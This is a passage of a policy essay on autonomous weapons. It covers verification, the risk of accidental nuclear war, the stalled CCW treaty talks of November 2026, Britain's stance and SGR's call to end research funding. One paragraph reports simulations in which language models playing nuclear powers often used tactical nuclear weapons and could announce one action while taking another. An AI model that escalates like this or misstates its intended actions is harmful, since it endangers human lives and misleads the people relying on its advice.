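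Parkinson has an answer to this, because he mainly recommends mutual restraint through arms control and disarmament treaties. SGR's demand that Britain end certain research funding is different, since Britain could do that alone. But Parkinson goes too far when he says that building trust is the "only way out" of an arms race. The battleship race between Britain and Germany before 1914 eased because Germany shifted money to its army, not because the two countries had come to trust each other. Trust can also be misplaced. After Nixon gave up biological weapons, the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning them and secretly expanded its own programme.

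A treaty between rivals therefore needs a way to detect cheating, which is unusually hard with autonomous weapons. Burt points out that operators can currently approve each attack by the newer drones, but that a minor upgrade could remove the need for approval. An inspector examining the aircraft might see no difference. Inspectors can count missiles and, with more difficulty, look for chemical stocks, but to check for autonomy they would need access to software that armies are determined to keep secret.

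Commanders may show some restraint. Kathleen McKendrick, a British Army major, argued in the World Economic Forum's *Banning autonomous weapons is not the answer* that common sense rules out letting machines use lethal force with unpredictable results. Most officers would probably agree in peacetime, but the attack Kokhanovskyy described suggests that some people will accept more risk when they are short of soldiers and the enemy is jamming their radios.

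### Accidental nuclear war

The most serious danger in the 2018 briefing is that false information could trigger a nuclear launch. Hundreds of American and Russian nuclear weapons are on high alert, so a president can order a launch when sensors seem to detect incoming missiles, before any have landed, and has only minutes to decide. A faulty sensor, a computer error, a human mistake or malware planted by an enemy could make it look as if an attack were under way. Simms and Parkinson feared that machine learning would make such malware more sophisticated. Parkinson added in 2020 that increasing computer control and faster missiles were shortening the time for decisions.

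False alarms are a proven danger. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be false. The evidence on cyber attack is less direct. Simms and Parkinson cited Stuxnet, the malware that damaged an Iranian nuclear plant that was cut off from the internet. Stuxnet proves that attackers can reach isolated computers, but not that they can fake a convincing missile attack. AI could also reduce the danger by improving the detection of surprise attacks, which Russell lists among the military uses he would not ban.

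A ban on autonomous weapons would not address most of this chain, because a warning system does not attack anyone, malware that corrupts it does not select people to kill, and a misled president is still a human making the decision. A ban would apply if a state let software launch nuclear weapons by itself, but *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have already said in some form that humans will stay in control. Taking missiles off high alert would do more, because it would give leaders time to check a warning. Parkinson's slides match remedies to dangers better than the briefing does, because they list nuclear treaties separately from a treaty on autonomous weapons.

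A ban could help earlier, by making a conventional clash less likely to grow into a nuclear crisis. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the fear of "flash wars", in which autonomous weapons escalate a conflict faster than anyone intended. Suppose two navies send autonomous boats into a disputed strait. One boat mistakes a manoeuvre for an attack and fires, the other side's boats fire back, and both fleets lose vessels before an officer looks at a screen. A human crew might have noticed that the other side was backing off. Rautenbach's *Play to prevent* reports the worry that autonomous systems could miss such signals.

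No such war has happened, and an Australian defence paper in The Forge notes the lack of real-world examples. The nearest cases involve automated air defences, and none of them set off a series of automated responses. American Patriot batteries twice attacked friendly aircraft in 2003, and Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner in 2020. Burt blames such failures on the speed of the systems, the complexity of their tasks and the demands on their operators.

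*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports 21 simulated games in which three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides announced an intended action and then chose an actual one, which could be different, without seeing the other's choice. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because random accidents in the simulation made its chosen action more extreme. The models sometimes reduced the violence but never made a concession.

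GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. The deadline was the final turn of the game, not a limit on thinking time, so the result is better evidence of how the model behaves when it is about to lose than of the danger Parkinson sees in short decision times. Payne also acknowledges that the games with deadlines had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference.

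Other tests have produced much less nuclear violence. Jensen and colleagues gave eight models a set of crises and asked what a state should do. Depending on the model, 8% to 23% of recommendations were for a nuclear threat or nuclear use, and no model recommended actual use more than about 2% of the time. Much of the difference may be because these models gave a single recommendation, whereas Payne's fought long contests that they could win or lose. The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer all five times they were asked an escalation question in only 43% of cases. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear powers with a border dispute. They expected escalation, but the players avoided war in the first game.

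A critic of Payne's study wrote in War on the Rocks that it reveals more about how language models play games than about how humans would handle a nuclear crisis. The criticism is fair, but it would be less reassuring if leaders began to rely on the models for advice. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that no method can yet verify that an advanced model will not make catastrophically escalatory decisions in military use. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would not cover advisory software, but it could reduce the danger of weapons reacting to one another in seconds, which none of these simulations tested.

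## The remedies: a UN treaty and an end to UK research funding

SGR wants Britain to support a UN treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons and to stop funding certain research. Britain could end the funding on its own, but a treaty needs other governments, and in November 2026 they could not agree even to start negotiating one.

### How the CCW makes rules

States adopted the CCW in 1980 as a framework, and most of its rules on weapons are in separate protocols. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, counts five protocols, each covering one category of weapon. A protocol binds only the states that join it, and by May 2026, 111 of the CCW's 128 members had joined the ban on blinding lasers.

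A government that dislikes a proposed protocol can stay out of it, and the consensus rule also lets it stop everyone else from adopting it. It rarely needs to use this veto openly, since the threat is usually enough to make the others weaken the text. The CCW last restricted a weapon in 1996, when its members tightened the rules on mines. Its newest protocol, from 2003, deals with clearing up explosives after a war.

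According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, members held three informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons between 2014 and 2016, then set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) open to every member. In 2019 they endorsed 11 guiding principles. Under these, IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons, humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, states should consider the risk of terrorists acquiring them, and policy should not hamper peaceful uses of the technology. The principles are not binding and prohibit nothing. Klare (2022) reported in *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* that the next review conference, in December 2021, ended without binding controls.

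In 2023 the members asked the GGE to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group's Dutch chair revised a draft from session to session, and the group adopted a final version by consensus in September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the report "significantly watered down".

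According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), under the surviving text states should keep the weapons under responsible human command, limit the types of target and the area and duration of an operation, and be able to switch the weapons off where feasible. They should also guard against operators trusting the machine too much. But the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) complained that the group had not agreed on any specific prohibition. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behaviour users cannot predict.

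### The conference of November 2026

The GGE's mandate was about to expire, so the Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, had to decide what came next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a protocol within a year. Before the conference, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) described a slower timetable proposed by Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee. The United States preferred a non-binding document.

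| Proposal | What states would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A new protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A new protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument of undecided legal force | 2028 | 10 a year |

The Americans argued that governments could revise a non-binding document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. Those are advantages, but skipping ratification is less impressive when the first version could take three years to write.

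Supporters of a treaty were in the majority. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). If all 98 belong to the CCW, they make up about three-quarters of its members. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) puts general support for a binding instrument at 130 states, but that includes some outside the CCW. In October, 163 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution urging CCW members to move to negotiations. The resolution did not settle whether the result should be binding, so a government could vote for it without wanting a treaty.

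The size of the majority made little difference. Magnus Løvold followed the last night of the talks for a newsletter published by Lex International, which campaigns for new law. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that the majority had given up its demand for a protocol by about 2:00 on Saturday morning. The draft at that point would have had states "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected both to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 the drafters had replaced the first with "elaborate" and deleted the second.

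Under the final decision, the GGE will meet for ten days in 2027 and ten in 2028, then recommend whether the members should adopt its instrument as a binding protocol. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quoted Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, calling this a "significant achievement", and Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, saying states were "pushing the can down the road". Nakamitsu has a point, because the group must now write an instrument and not just a list of elements. But it must agree its recommendation by consensus, so any single government will again be able to block a treaty in 2028.

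### What Britain wants

Britain's position at the conference is unclear. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, lists it among countries that resisted a binding law and wanted a non-binding agreement. But the list also includes France and Germany, which had joined about 50 states in October in calling for a mandate to negotiate. Britain had not joined that call, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), so the description fits Britain better than France or Germany.

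It also fits what British ministers and diplomats had been saying. In a 2024 submission to the UN, the United Kingdom said it saw "no gap" in existing law that needed new binding rules. When a peer asked that October whether the government supported a treaty, Coaker (2024), in *Autonomous Weapons*, pointed to the talks in Geneva. A year later an MP asked about treaty negotiations in 2027, and Doughty (2025), in *Autonomous Weapons*, replied that the CCW was the appropriate forum because it was "inclusive, expert and consensus based".

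Britain has been more positive about the draft text than about a treaty. In a working paper that November, the United Kingdom (2025) called the text the "best opportunity" for the GGE to fulfil its mandate and a basis for further discussion. But two months earlier, Britain did not sign a statement by 42 states that the same text was ready for negotiation. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* contrasted this silence with Britain's repeated claim that it prefers to work through the CCW. Fourteen NATO members, including France and Germany, had signed, so NATO membership did not rule out signing.

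Campaigners also object to how Britain defines the weapons. In 2017 the Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems capable of "understanding higher-level intent and direction". A drone that searches a valley and attacks whatever resembles a rocket launcher has no such understanding, so it would not count as autonomous. A Lords committee on AI said in 2018 that Britain's definition differed from those of most other governments. The definition made it easy for ministers to say that Britain had no plans to build fully autonomous weapons, because nobody knew how to build a system that met it. In 2023 a second Lords committee urged the government to adopt a working definition, but the government declined.

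The GGE's definition is much closer to the one campaigners use. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The final version excludes weapons for which the person planning the attack chooses the specific target and time. Britain did not block that version in September or its endorsement in November. At least for the purposes of the talks, it has therefore gone along with a definition under which a drone can be an autonomous weapon without understanding anything.

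### Ban, regulate or rely on existing law?

SGR's outright ban is the simplest of the four main positions to explain and probably the hardest to turn into law. It would make every weapon covered by the definition illegal, so a slightly broad definition would ban ships' missile defences, which even the campaign's former co-ordinator considers acceptable. A narrow definition might ban nothing. In 2022, for example, China proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but its criteria included being impossible to switch off and learning to exceed human expectations, and few armies would want such a weapon.

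The 2018 briefing called for a ban on development as well as deployment. Banning development makes verification even harder, because inspectors would have to look for software that might exist only on a laptop. Russia, Israel and the United States would almost certainly refuse to join such a treaty.

The two-tier approach that Stop Killer Robots now favours would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The prohibitions would cover weapons that target people and those that users cannot adequately understand or control. This makes the overall definition of an autonomous weapon less important, because a ship's missile defence could count as one and remain legal but regulated. The boundary between the tiers creates a new problem, because a drone designed to hunt trucks does not officially target people, but most trucks have drivers. Edwards (2026) reports in *US will say "no"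 to global ban on killer robots* that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, wants to prohibit weapons that target people "by design or in practice". A strict reading of that phrase might rule out autonomous attacks on any crewed vehicle, including a tank, which is much more than many of the treaty's supporters would accept.

Verification would still be difficult under a two-tier approach, but investigators could check some of the rules after an attack. Flight logs and wreckage could show whether a weapon stayed within a limit of one hour and five square kilometres, whereas an inspector may not be able to tell in advance what a drone's software will do. Such checks would depend on armies handing over their records. Major powers are a larger obstacle than verification. The prohibitions were what the GGE could not agree on in September, and Russia would not accept even a mention of them in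 November.

Regulation without a ban is most likely to attract those powers, since they have already accepted much of its content in the GGE's text. Clear limits on time, area and targets would also help with the accountability problem, because a commander who ignored them would be at fault even if she had not foreseen the particular mistake. But the powers accepted the text as a set of elements with no legal force, and it mostly repeats duties that IHL already imposes. States could agree to "appropriate" limits and then disagree about whether these allowed a week-long search of an entire province.

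Britain argues that existing law is enough, which would avoid the work of drafting a treaty. International humanitarian law already binds the major powers, and it covers every weapon, so no one has to define autonomous weapons first. But it is hard to enforce, since few states seem to review new weapons and outsiders can rarely check the results. Its general duties also leave each army to decide how much a commander must know about a weapon before launching it. If states agree on the answer, as British officials suggest, they should lose little by writing it into a treaty.

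British officials have also argued that a treaty would hamper legitimate development. Leyla Manthorpe Rizatepe replied in SGR's journal in 2021 that a well-drafted treaty could permit lawful uses. The blinding laser protocol supports her argument, because it bans lasers designed to cause permanent blindness but allows armies to keep laser rangefinders and target designators, even though these can damage eyes by accident. However, that distinction was easier to draw, because a laser weapon built to blind people differs physically from a rangefinder, while a drone that needs human permission to attack may differ only in a setting from one that does not. A company unsure whether the treaty would ban its product might abandon a lawful project. Manthorpe Rizatepe is also defending a treaty with exceptions, which is closer to the two-tier approach than to SGR's own demand.

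The two-tier approach looks the best of the four on its merits, because it can stop the most dangerous uses without outlawing missile defence. None of the four solves the problem of verification, but that alone is not decisive, since states have largely observed the blinding laser protocol without inspectors. However, they had little to gain from breaking that protocol, and they would have more to gain from breaking limits on autonomous drones.

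### A treaty outside the CCW

After the conference, Max Tegmark urged frustrated states to "take the issue elsewhere" in a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026). The convention itself may offer a way round the deadlock. Stop Killer Robots (2026) notes that under Article 8 a majority of the members, currently 65, can convene a conference to negotiate a new protocol. But the same article requires states to adopt new protocols in the same way as the convention, which they adopted by consensus. Russia probably could not prevent such a conference, but it might be able to block the protocol.

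Governments could instead negotiate a separate treaty, as those frustrated with the CCW did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions treaty, told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. They could also use the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* adds to these options regional forums in Latin America and Africa, where groups of states have already called for regulation.

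Britain cannot easily object in principle to leaving the CCW, because it joined both earlier treaties and promised in its 2025 working paper to keep encouraging other states to join them. Article 36 had already urged the government, in *Lords Inquiry on AI in weapons systems*, not to treat the CCW as the only possible forum.

Treaties like these can influence states that don't join them. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster bombs, stopped making them in 2016, partly because of political pressure, although the United States had never joined the ban. This influence has limits in wartime. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions since 2022, and the United States supplied some of Ukraine's. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in 2025. Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia, Finland and Poland have also left the landmine treaty, because they fear a Russian attack and think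 mines would help them resist it.

Autonomous drones would tempt such countries even more, since drones are already central to the fighting in Ukraine. A separate treaty would therefore probably bind mostly states that face no immediate threat. It could still be useful if some of those states make components, because they could refuse to export them for banned weapons. It might also let the majority agree on real prohibitions, and the major powers would then have to explain why they rejected them. But Britain and like-minded states would lose a forum where Russia and the United States at least discuss specific limits. The CCW group meets again in March 2027 regardless, so states could pursue both routes.

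### Ending research funding

SGR submitted its demand about research funding to the government's Integrated Review in 2020. When the government published the review's conclusions in March 2021, it instead promised at least £6.6 billion for military research and development over four years, with AI among the priorities.

The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 recommended spending at least 10% of the equipment budget on novel technologies. Ministers ring-fenced £400 million for a new body, UK Defence Innovation, and planned a "digital targeting web" for 2027, which would link sensors, commanders and weapons so that forces could strike faster. Faster links can leave the people involved with less time to think, even though they do not make a weapon autonomous.

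Luke Pollard, then armed forces minister, told MPs that the review envisaged networks of "crewed, uncrewed and autonomous systems" and that compliance with IHL was "absolutely essential", according to Westminster Brief. An MP then asked what the government was doing to prevent harm from autonomy, quoting the review's warning that Britain's competitors were unlikely to follow common ethical standards. That warning is a reason to want a treaty, but it is also commonly given as a reason not to wait for one.

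Cutting research funds has an advantage over a treaty because no foreign government can veto the cuts. But much of the research also has uses other than weapons. Software that lets a drone fly without satellite navigation could help it find a missing walker in a valley or carry a bomb through enemy jamming. Joseph Redmon, who created a popular open-source program for detecting objects in images, stopped his research in the field in 2020 because of its military uses and its effects on privacy. He had not been working on weapons, but SGR's demand is broad enough to cover work like his.

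Even an openly military project can be hard to classify. Britain is developing cheap air defence weapons with four European partners. Pollard (2026), in *Autonomous Weapons*, said in March that the project was entering the industrial selection phase. Such interceptors shoot at drones and missiles, and most campaigners would allow them if they were regulated. But software that picks out a small drone against a cluttered background could later help another weapon pick out a car.

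Parkinson has told campaigners to concentrate on universities, where researchers have had at least one success with a narrower demand. In 2018 more than 50 AI researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university that had opened a laboratory with the arms company Hanwha Systems. They called it off within days, after KAIST's president promised that the university would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The researchers had not asked KAIST to give up all military work, let alone all work on machine vision. A British university could write a similar condition into its contracts, although it would lose much of its control over how the research was used once it published the results.

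The Pentagon's Maven project is a less encouraging example. After thousands of employees protested, Google announced in 2018 that it would not renew its contract, but other companies continued the work, and American forces used Maven in the Iran war. Work on autonomous weapons could likewise continue without British funding, since the Pentagon spends dozens of times as much as Britain on military research and development. British cuts might delay British weapons without delaying anyone else's. SGR's demand covers research but not purchases, so the armed forces could still buy autonomous drones from abroad, and Britain would have fewer engineers who understood how they fail.

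The demand could also obstruct the regulation that many campaigners want. To ban unpredictable weapons, governments need reliable ways to measure how predictable a weapon is, which they don't yet have. Research on testing could supply them, but SGR's wording might stop that research because it would also remove an obstacle to deployment. A narrower rule would end public funding for software that selects people as targets and fires without approval, but keep it for testing and defences. SGR's earlier proposal to spend 20% of AI research budgets on assessing benefits and harms could have paid for some of that testing.
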